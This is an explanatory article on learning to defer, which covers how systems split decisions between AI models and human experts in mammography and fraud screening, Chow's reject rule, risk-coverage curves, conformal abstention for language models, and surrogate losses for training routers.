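# Learning to Defer: Dividing Decisions Between AI Systems and Human Experts

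## How a case is routed to a machine or a person

Learning to defer is a machine learning technique for dividing decisions between an AI system and a human expert. The system decides some cases itself and passes the others to the expert. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea under that name, and researchers have since worked on versions for chest X-rays, breast cancer screening and payment fraud.

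A learning-to-defer system has three parts. The model is a program that has learned from past cases to make a prediction about a new one, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The expert is a human who can make the same judgment, often with information that the model lacks (a doctor can order another test). The router is the rule that sends each case to the model or the expert; technical papers also call it a rejector or a deferral policy. Sending a case to the expert is called deferral, and a case sent there is a deferred case. A case that the model decides without human review is a machine-decided case.

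### One mammogram

In most organised European screening programmes two radiologists read every mammogram. If at least one of them flags it, a consensus or arbitration process usually settles what happens next, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a system that would take over part of the work of one of those two readers. (Vara, a Berlin company that employs several of them, paid for the study.)

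A neural network examines the four standard X-ray views of a mammogram and produces one score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more suspicion of cancer. The router compares that score with two cut-offs. The machine's reading stands as "normal" if the score is below the lower cut-off and as "suspicious" if it is above the upper one. Anything in between goes to the radiologist, who reads the images without seeing the model's classification.

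Each cut-off, or threshold, is the score at which a case passes between machine and human. Coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides alone. Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds using one set of past German examinations, then tested the system on others, including some from two screening sites whose data had not been used to train the model. At those two sites, the machine correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations as normal. The system's sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was 89.8%, against 87.2% for a radiologist reading every examination, and its specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 94.3%, against 93.4%. The same model reading every examination alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures.

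These figures come from a simulation in which no radiologist worked with the system. The records included only cancers that screening had found, so a tumour that both original readers missed could not count for or against the machine.

The results depend a good deal on the thresholds. Two runs used the same model, radiologists, women and upper threshold, but different lower thresholds. With the stricter lower threshold, the model cleared 44.5% of the examinations at those two sites, with a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 94.0%. With the looser one, it cleared 73.8%. Sensitivity fell to 86.8%, about level with the unaided radiologist, and specificity rose to 95.9%.

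Somebody therefore has to say what a human reading is worth. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey of the field, point out that a model free to decline cases at no charge can avoid every error by declining all of them. The usual remedy is a deferral cost, a number in the system's objective that says how expensive a human decision is compared with an error. A developer can instead fix a minimum coverage and minimise errors subject to that, which comes to the same thing mathematically. (For a model that merely declines to answer, Chow's rule of 1970 tells the developer where the cut should go.)

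In an invented example, each wrong decision has a cost of 1 and the deferral cost is 0.01. The model has an 8% chance of being wrong about a certain mammogram, and the radiologist has a 5% chance. The machine's expected cost is 0.08 and the radiologist's is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the router defers to the radiologist. If a hospital short of radiologists raises the deferral cost to 0.04, the radiologist's expected cost rises to 0.09, and the router gives the same mammogram to the machine.

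The sum also assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred women an 8% chance of cancer, about eight of them have it. A neural network's raw score of 0.08 may not correspond to an 8% chance. The mammogram system avoids this problem by using the score only to rank examinations and by setting the thresholds according to how past examinations turned out.

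### Why divide the cases at all

One reason to divide cases between machines and people is that experts are scarce. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend nearly all their screening time on normal images. The same paper cites a 60% rise in workload among academic radiologists in the United States between 2008 and 2020. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes streams of thousands of online purchases a day, of which human fraud analysts review a small fraction, perhaps 5%.

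The other reason to divide cases between people and machines is that they get different ones wrong. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%, but dividing the images between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. This was partly because the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images and did much worse than its average on a small remainder. Doctors who no longer had to read the easy images could also give the hard ones extra readings, which reduced errors further.

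That gain depends on the human doing well on cases the machine handles poorly, which is not guaranteed. Punzi and colleagues warn that if a system defers only difficult decisions to the expert, the expert may struggle with them too.

### Deferral and decision support

Decision support is a more familiar use of AI in hospitals. A person decides every case and sees the machine's advice. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, sorts screening studies by where the AI sits. In two studies, radiologists made all the decisions and could call up heat-maps and scores as they read. In "gatekeeper triage", the software clears the lowest-risk examinations by itself, between 20% and 70% depending on the study. "Decision referral" adds automatic recall of the women with the highest scores. These last two are forms of deferral because some readings involve no radiologist.

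The same software can be used for deferral or decision support. Leibig and colleagues simulated deferral, but they expected that in a real clinic the radiologist would receive the machine's "normal" result as a prefilled report to accept or change. This is decision support, and how much work it saves depends on how quickly radiologists sign the reports.

This arrangement also lets radiologists disagree with the software. In the German rollout that *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports, 8,032 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group went to a consensus conference although the software had tagged them as normal, and 20 of them led to a cancer diagnosis. The programme would have missed those 20 if the tag had been final for every reader. The software's warnings, when radiologists accepted them, led to 204 diagnoses.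 In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that a Spanish study of 31,301 women tested a stronger arrangement alongside standard double reading, in which low-risk mammograms were counted as normal with no radiologist reading them.

Some designs mix deferral with advice. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, built a router for chest X-rays with three options: the machine alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the machine's advice. They separated the last two because advice helped radiologists with some findings but not others. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) never lets the machine decide. Its policy controls only which information the human sees, whereas deferral allocates the authority to decide.

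### Three designs for the router

The simplest router is a confidence threshold. It looks at how sure the model is and defers the doubtful cases, as in the mammogram system. When the rule takes no account of the human's ability, the arrangement is selective prediction, or abstention: the model declines to answer, and what happens to the case afterwards is somebody else's concern. (The mammogram thresholds are a partial exception, since Leibig and colleagues picked them by looking at the combined results of machine and radiologists.)

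Madras and colleagues explain how a confidence threshold can go wrong. A model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, may be poor at detecting the rare kind without pigment, so the threshold sends those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, deferring makes a missed diagnosis more likely, and the model should have kept the cases. Madras and colleagues also prove that if the expert's expected error is the same on every case, this problem disappears and learning to defer reduces to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty per deferral. A confidence threshold is therefore a reasonable design for an expert who is equally good at every case, but real experts are better at some cases than others.

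Error comparison estimates how likely the model and the human each are to be wrong on a given case. Raghu and colleagues subtract the algorithm's predicted error from the doctors' predicted error to get a triage score for each image. They rank all the images by this score and give the algorithm those at the top, where its advantage is largest.

CoDoC, a system from Google, makes a similar comparison with much less information. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), CoDoC needs three facts about each past patient: the existing model's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease, as determined by a biopsy, for example. It uses a few hundred of these records to learn whether the machine or the clinician has been right more often at each level of the score. In their example, CoDoC accepts the machine's answer when the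 score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician when it is in between.

In use, this is a pair of thresholds, but developers find them differently. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, point out that a small set of past cases contains few patients with the disease, so many pairs of thresholds fit it equally well but may perform very differently on new patients. They smooth the records into curves before comparing the machine with the clinician, then set the thresholds where one overtakes the other. The method doesn't inspect or alter the diagnostic model, which matters because regulation or commercial secrecy often forbids changing it. However, a router that uses only the score must treat two scans with the same score alike, even if one is of a type that radiologists often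 misread. For two of the five commercial tuberculosis detectors they tested, no way of deferring based on the score could have brought a significant improvement.

Joint training builds the model and the router together. Madras and colleagues train both on the errors of the whole system, counting the human's errors on deferred cases along with the machine's errors on the rest. The model can then specialise. It need not be any good at cases that the human will handle, and it can put its capacity into the others. (The training objectives that make this work are a technical subject of their own.)

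Leitão and colleagues use fraud detection to illustrate the drawbacks of specialisation. Analysts like to see the model's score when they examine a suspicious purchase, but a model that has specialised in the cases it keeps does not produce useful scores for the cases it defers. It also cannot take over those cases if the analysts are off sick. Joint training requires a recorded human decision for every training case, which a team that reviews only the hardest 5% of purchases does not provide.

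Unlike a confidence threshold, both error comparison and joint training can keep cases away from an expert because of the expert's own record. Madras and colleagues recommend this for fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients and the model's are less so, the router should defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor, which can happen without the doctor knowing.

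### Who chose the deferred cases

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, and not only machines, govern and answer for a consequential decision. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for international law to require such control over individual attacks. The term is still used in that debate, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to preserve such control.

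It has been unclear from early on what people are meant to have control over. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observes in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* that people took up the phrase "meaningful human control" but dropped the words "individual attacks". The phrase could then refer to control over a whole weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Philosophers have proposed their own conditions for control, but this ambiguity is enough to cause problems for deferral. For example, a radiologist may have complete control over every mammogram that reaches her but no control over those that don't.

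Raghu and colleagues say that automation includes "the meta-decision of which instances of the task to automate". In the mammogram system, a network computes the score used for that decision, and developers set the thresholds based on past examinations and their view of how to balance missed cancers against false alarms. No person considers whether a particular woman's images should go to a human reader.

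*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the survey, calls the routing "an additional machine step". It also claims that deferral gives humans more control over the AI than plain oversight, where a person sees each prediction and can overturn it. The claim has some support, since the expert has full authority over the deferred cases and people set the costs and thresholds in advance. But the machine selects which cases reach the expert, and she cannot reject its answers on the rest. A radiologist cannot overturn a "normal" result on a mammogram she never opens, as she could if she were overseeing every prediction.

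## The mathematics of a model that may decline to answer

The simplest router, a confidence threshold, has the oldest theory. C. K. Chow studied it in a 1957 paper on character recognition. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best possible rule for refusing a case and how refusals trade off against errors.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and a deferral has a loss of c in every case. The model gives each possible class a probability, and its best answer is the class with the highest one, p. That answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. The model should therefore answer when p is at least 1 − c and defer otherwise, though either choice is equally good when p equals 1 − c. This rule minimizes the expected loss in each case, so no other rule can have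 a lower expected loss overall.

With c = 0.1, the model answers when it is at least 90% sure. If p is 0.99, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60 in five cases, the model answers the first three and defers the other two, for a total expected loss of 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.34. The total would be 0.69 if it answered all five and 0.50 if it deferred all five.

The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, it doesn't matter whether the model is 88% or 96% sure, because both are above 80%.

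Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a general form of the rule that allows some mistakes to be worse than others: find the answer with the lowest expected loss, and defer if that loss is still above c. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed cancer, 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.02 for a radiologist's reading (c). If the probability of cancer is q, the expected loss is q for answering "normal" and 0.1 × (1 − q) for answering "suspicious". Both are above 0.02 when q is between 0.02 and 0.8, so the radiologist gets those cases. The cut-offs are not symmetric around 0.5 because a missed cancer has a larger loss than a false alarm.

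A hospital that finds it hard to set a penalty for deferral can instead set a minimum coverage, or cap the average error among the answered cases and answer as many as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that under each approach the best rule is to answer the cases with the lowest expected error, up to some cut-off, though cases exactly on the cut-off may need a coin toss. The cut-off applies to each case's expected error, so it differs from the cap on the average. With a 10% cap on average error, the model could answer four of the five cases above, since their average expected error is about 7%. Chow's rule with c = 0.1 defers the fourth, because that case has a 15% chance of error.

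### The risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the trade-off its standard form. They set coverage against selective risk, the average loss on the cases that the model answers, which is simply the error rate if every mistake counts the same. Each threshold gives one pair of numbers, and all the pairs together make the risk-coverage curve. For the five cases it looks like this:

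| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Expected error among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 3.0% |
| 0.92 | 60% | 4.7% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 7.3% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 13.8% |

At one end of the curve, the model answers every case, as an ordinary classifier does. At the other end, it has the highest coverage at which it is certain never to err. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some data this coverage is zero, meaning the model refuses every case, even with simple linear classifiers and even when a perfect classifier exists.

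Arithmetic alone also limits how few cases a model can decline and still meet a target error rate. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target error rate on the cases it answers is α. Declining a share a of the cases removes at most a of the errors, which leaves at least μ − a errors among 1 − a answers. To meet the target, a must be at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this bound to Kotte, who showed that it applies to every method that makes no assumptions about the data. A model that is wrong 30% of the time must decline at least 26% of its cases to reach 5%, and declining that few is enough only if it would have got every declined case wrong.

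### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

A developer doesn't know the true curve and has to estimate it from a sample. The threshold that looks best on the sample may look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, deal with this by choosing a target error rate and a small probability δ that the procedure may fail. Their method then works as follows:

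1. Collect labelled cases that played no part in training the model, and sort them by the model's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list and count the model's mistakes on the cases above it.
3. Convert that count into an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the range. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 rounds. Return the final threshold and its bound.

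The bound in the third step is the error rate at which the chance of seeing no more mistakes than were observed would be exactly δ. If the model makes no mistakes in n answers, the bound b satisfies (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For δ = 0.001, the model needs 688 correct answers in a row to bring b below 1%. The search tries several thresholds, and each adds a chance that a lucky sample will make the bound too low, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of rounds. With 13 rounds, the model needs 943 correct answers in a row instead of 688.

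They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. For a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. It declined the other 21.4%, whereas with a perfect ranking it would have declined about 5.5% by Kotte's formula. Harder tasks require the network to decline more images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it answered only 21% of images for a 2% target.

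### Conformal methods and language models

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out cases to turn a model's scores into a guarantee. The basic version returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%. It uses the model's scores to measure how unusual the true label is in each held-out case, then sets a cut-off that about 95% of these measurements fall within. For a new case, it keeps every label that falls within the cut-off. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses these sets to route cases. If the set has exactly one label, the machine's answer stands; otherwise, the case goes to an expert. However, the 95% is an average over all cases, so the error rate among the single-label cases could be higher than 5%.

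Other conformal methods control that error rate directly. *Learn then Test* (2021) tests each candidate threshold statistically. For a model that may abstain, it uses the same kind of exact binomial calculation as Geifman and El-Yaniv.

Deciding when to abstain is harder for language models because they have no fixed list of possible answers. The method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) samples several answers to a question and has the model itself rate how similar they are. If the answers differ by more than a threshold set using held-out questions, the method returns "I don't know".

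The usefulness of such a method depends on which error rate it bounds. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work bounded the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. If a model answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong, that rate is only 10%, but the error rate among its answers is 50%, which is the figure that matters to anyone relying on them.

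Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* why the second figure is harder to control. Standard conformal risk control assumes that a stricter threshold never makes the loss on any case worse. But a stricter threshold can also discard correct answers, which raises the share of wrong answers among those that remain. The guarantee for Lin and Dong's solution holds only in the limit of a very large held-out set. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) obtains a bound for finite samples by measuring how much the chosen threshold moves when the data change slightly.

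With a target error rate of 15%, Lin and Dong's models had an average error rate of 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical multiple-choice questions. The method met its target, but the models answered only 46.2% of the conversational questions and 58.7% of the medical ones. These were small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and a more accurate model could decline far fewer questions for the same target.

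### What the guarantee depends on

Chow's rule needs a well-calibrated model. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. If a model reports 95% confidence on cases that it gets right only 85% of the time, the rule with c = 0.1 answers them, for an expected loss of 0.15 each, when declining would have a loss of 0.1.

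Choosing the threshold on held-out data, as in the mammogram system, avoids this problem, but scores that rank wrong answers above right ones still reduce coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reports that recalibrating the model does little to fix the ranking, because many corrections rescale the confidence scores without changing the order of the cases. On CIFAR-100, the most widely used correction brought confidence closer to accuracy but hardly narrowed the gap between the real curve and the ideal one. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it the most, because it reordered the cases.

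The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out sample, so it does not cover a change in the data. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs, and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. The curve fell further below the ideal as the corruption worsened, because the model was making mistakes with high confidence. A router that relied on that confidence would accept those mistakes instead of deferring the cases. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which tunes thresholds for language models on held-out questions, does not claim a guarantee when the questions change.

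Even a modest change in the mix of cases can push a model's error rate over its limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) sorted questions into groups, such as easy and hard, and varied the proportions. With a single threshold set to keep the average error within a budget, errors exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials. They then gave each group its own threshold, with a broader one to fall back on. On a set of science questions, two of their three small models stayed within budget in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a second benchmark, one of the two declined every question. Each group also needs enough held-out cases. Salem and colleagues leave out any group with fewer than 30, because even a perfect record on so few cases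 cannot establish a low error rate.

### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Abstention can also make a model less accurate for some groups while its average accuracy improves. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. They divided each dataset into groups by answer and cue, then tracked the group with the lowest accuracy as the model abstained more. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets.

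| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
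| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the cases with margins near zero, whether the answers are right or wrong. If most of a group's margins are well above zero, this removes a large share of its errors. If most are below zero, it removes a large share of its right answers. In an invented example, two groups have margins that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the model drops every case with a confidence below 1. Accuracy rises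 from 93% to 99% in the group centred on 1.5 and falls from 31% to 18% in the group centred on −0.5. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

In the X-ray dataset, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lung by looking for the chest tube that doctors often use to treat it. The model then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. If it is confident that such a patient is healthy, the router leaves the case with the model and no doctor sees it.

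Jones and colleagues chose datasets where models were already known to rely on such cues, so the effect's size on other data is uncertain. They also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to do as well as possible on the worst group, abstention improved that group's accuracy on every dataset. This training requires group labels, which developers often lack.

### A human who is equally good at everything

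These guarantees cover only the cases that the machine answers. The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of all images but on only 0.92% of those it answered under the 1% target. Nearly all its errors were therefore on the images it declined, about 27% of which it would have gotten wrong. Handing those images to a human improves the overall result only if the human is wrong on fewer than 27% of them. That is easy with photographs of cats and trucks, but it may not be with ambiguous scans.

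Chow's rule cannot take this into account, because c is the same for every case. Madras and colleagues proved that a constant c suits an expert whose expected error is the same on every case, but human accuracy varies. In one of the datasets that Bary and colleagues use, the people labelling noisy photographs were right 85.9% of the time on average, with a spread of 8.3 points. The system chooses among them based on which labels each person confuses.

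Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, a doctor's time adds a loss of 0.02 per scan, and the doctor is wrong on 8% of scans, so c = 0.1. The model is 85% sure about each of two scans, so Chow's rule defers both. But the doctor is wrong on 2% of scans like the first and 30% of scans like the second. The expected loss from deferring is therefore 0.04 for the first scan and 0.32 for the second, compared with 0.15 for either if the model answers. The doctor should read only the first scan, but Chow's rule can't separate the two for any value of c, because the model is equally confident about both.

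## Training a router that knows what the human is good at

To tell those two scans apart, a router needs a second estimate: how likely the doctor is to be right about each one. The deferral loss of Madras and colleagues, which counts the errors of the whole system, brings the doctor's record into training. If s is 1 for a deferred case and 0 for any other, each past case adds

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (human's loss + c)

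to the total, where c is the deferral cost and may be zero.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out which router makes this total smallest when a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0. Let m be the probability that the model's best answer is right and h the probability that the human is right. The expected loss is 1 − m if the model decides and 1 − h if the human does. With no deferral cost, the best router therefore defers whenever h is at least m. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule with a cost: defer when h is at least m + c. The human then has to be better than the model by a margin of c. (If the expected loss of deferring is the same for every case, this is Chow's rule again.)

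Here h is an average over all cases in which the router receives the same input. A doctor may know a patient's history when the router has only the scan. Two patients with identical scans then get identical routing, even if one patient's history makes the diagnosis obvious.

### Three groups of cases

Suppose 1,000 past cases fall into three groups, and the model is well calibrated, so its confidence in each group equals its accuracy there.

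| Group | Cases | Model right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 99% | 95% |
| B | 200 | 70% | 60% |
| C | 100 | 75% | 95% |

Different routers then give these results:

| Router | Deferred cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 0 | 90.8% |
| Human decides everything | 1,000 | 88.0% |
| Defer below 80% confidence | 300 | 90.8% |
| Defer below 72% confidence | 200 | 88.8% |
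| Defer only group C | 100 | 92.8% |

The 80% threshold sends groups B and C to the human, who gets 20 more cases right in C than the model would and 20 fewer in B. The human makes 300 decisions, and overall accuracy does not change. Lowering the threshold to 72% reduces accuracy because it defers only group B. No confidence threshold can defer C without B, since the model's confidence is lower in B.

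The optimal rule compares the last two columns of the first table and defers only group C. This is more accurate than using either the model or the human alone, even though the human is less accurate than the model overall. A deferral cost doesn't change these decisions until it passes 0.20, the human's advantage in group C. Above that, the router defers no cases.

The router has to use past cases to learn where the human does better, because a developer doesn't start with tidy groups and known percentages.

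### Why the error count needs a substitute

It is hard to train neural networks by directly searching for the model and router that make the fewest errors on past cases. Neural networks learn by making many small changes to their internal numbers, each in a direction that lowers the loss. An error count rarely provides such a direction, because most small changes alter no decision. The count stays the same until a case switches between right and wrong, and then it jumps by one.

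Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth objective used in place of the error count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it yields the best router, given enough data and a rich enough model.

Madras and colleagues made their loss smooth by letting the router defer with some probability instead of always or never. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this approach, extended to several classes, is not consistent. When they tried it on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, the system learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images kept falling towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the model always looked like the better choice.

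Error comparison, the design that Raghu and colleagues used for eye photographs, trains one model for the task and another to predict the human's errors. It is consistent, but the first model learns nothing about the human, so it cannot specialise. Error comparison also needs more data. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who knew five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With only 2,000 training images, error comparison reached 62.3% accuracy and their own method reached 70.1%.

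### The softmax surrogate

Their method gives the model one more output than there are classes, labelled "defer". A function called softmax turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. If a class has the largest share, the model gives that class as its answer, and if "defer" has the largest share, the case goes to the human. The loss on one past case is

−log(share of the true class) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

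The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is zero when the true class has the whole share and grows without limit as that share approaches zero. The second term applies the same loss to "defer", but only when the human was right. When the human was wrong, any share given to "defer" is taken from the classes, so training reduces it.

Over many similar cases, the loss therefore pulls the "defer" share upwards a fraction h of the time. Mozannar and Sontag show that, at the minimum, a class with probability P has a share of P/(1 + h), and "defer" has a share of h/(1 + h). The denominators are the same, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when h is greater than the probability of the best class. That is the optimal rule, which makes the loss consistent. If the cases in the example have two possible answers, the ideal shares are:

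| Group | Likelier class | Other class | "Defer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.508 | 0.005 | 0.487 |
| B | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.385 | 0.128 | 0.487 |

"Defer" comes out on top only in group C.

Mozannar and Sontag also add an optional weight, α, to the first term in cases where the human was right. Setting α below 1 makes training put less emphasis on cases the human can already do. They ran 200 simulations in which the cases fell into two groups, the expert was as good as possible on one group, and the model was restricted to linear boundaries. With α = 0, their method beat error comparison by 6.4 percentage points on average. With α = 1, the only consistent setting, it only matched error comparison, because the simple model was still being fitted to the expert's cases as well as its own.

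### Humans who are right 150% of the time

The shares in the table can also be used to estimate the human's accuracy. In group C, dividing the "defer" share (0.487) by the classes' combined share (0.513) gives 0.95, the correct value. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that this works only while the "defer" share is at most one half. Softmax allows larger shares, and a share of 0.6 would give an estimated accuracy of 150%.

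They simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The trained system estimated the expert's accuracy at above 100% for 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. Even after they capped those estimates at 100%, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.6 percentage points.

The router may still send every case to the right place, because its choice depends only on which share is largest. But the estimate will mislead a hospital that uses it to judge how risky a deferral is, or a developer who subtracts a deferral cost from it.

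Verma and Nalisnick fix this by training each output as a separate yes-or-no classifier, so the "defer" output directly estimates the probability that the human is right. This one-vs-all loss is also consistent, and it reduced the average gap to 3.0 points. However, the class probabilities no longer add up to 1, so only the top one is usable.

### What a deferral cost does to training

Narasimhan and colleagues found a different fault, which appears when the deferral cost is above zero. Including a fixed cost in the softmax loss adds a term that slightly rewards every class, including the wrong ones. Suppose there are 100 classes, the deferral cost is 0.1, the human is sure to be wrong, and the true class is certain. The true class should get all of the probability, but at the minimum of the loss it gets 10%, and each of the other 99 classes gets 0.9%.

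The true class still has the largest ideal share, so the loss is still consistent. But with limited training data, the model can easily confuse two classes whose ideal shares are so close. On CIFAR-100, the model's accuracy fell as the cost rose, even on its training images. This is called underfitting. (Mozannar and Sontag's original formula differs slightly and has this problem only in cases the human gets wrong.) One-vs-all losses also underfit once they include a cost.

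Narasimhan and colleagues propose two repairs that keep the cost out of the model's training. The first trains without a cost, estimates m and h, and applies the rule with the cost afterwards, so a hospital can change the price of a radiologist's time without retraining anything. The second freezes the trained model and trains only the router, with the cost included. In tests on photographs, both were usually more accurate than the earlier losses for the same number of deferrals, especially when deferrals were few. The "experts" in these tests were other neural networks, so the tests don't show how well the repairs work with people. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of losses for routers added after training. One version leads to Chow's rule and another to a rule that includes the expert's performance.

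Training a router for a frozen model takes more data than one might expect. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, with one expert and no deferral cost, the router learns only from cases where either the model or the expert is right, but not both. If both are right or both are wrong, it makes no difference who decides. In the three-group example, if the model and the human err independently, only about 160 of the 1,000 cases would help train the router.

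### When a perfect split exists

Consistency assumes a model rich enough to represent any rule. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) tested linear models on simulated data that a flat boundary divides into two regions. The human is always right in the first region, and another flat boundary perfectly separates the two classes in the second. A linear router could therefore send the first region to the human and the second to a linear model, with no errors in either. The softmax loss, the one-vs-all loss, error comparison and the method of Madras and colleagues all failed to get close to zero errors, even as the training data grew.

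The softmax loss fails here because it penalises the model for cases it will never decide. Suppose the human is right about a case and the system gives "defer" a share of 0.98 and the true class 0.01. Deferring is a good decision, yet the loss is 4.63. The lowest possible loss for that case is 1.39, which requires splitting the share evenly between the two. A simple model trained to minimise the loss on every case ends up fitting neither region.

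Mozannar and colleagues replace it with

−2 × log(share of the true class + share of "defer" if the human was right).

For the same case, this loss is only 0.02, so the model can leave the case to the human with almost no penalty. If some model and router of the permitted kind make no errors together, minimising the loss provably finds such a pair. This guarantee, called realizable consistency, holds for linear models and many neural networks. However, the model may be very inaccurate on the cases it defers. Adding back some of the ordinary classification loss helps, but it removes the guarantee.

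They could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, so a single loss can have both guarantees.

Neither guarantee says that a computer can find the minimum in a reasonable time. Without deferral, finding a flat boundary that separates two classes perfectly is a routine calculation. With deferral, Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a linear model and router that do even slightly better than a coin toss, although a perfect pair exists. (The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP are different, as most computer scientists believe.)

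The proof uses a hypothetical human who answers "no" to everything. The system can then output "yes" only if the router keeps the case and the model outputs "yes", so two linear conditions must both hold. Computer scientists had already shown that learning such a pair of conditions from examples is hard. This result covers the worst case, and real data may be easier. In the simulations where a perfect pair of model and router existed, ordinary training with the new loss reached zero errors on the training data.

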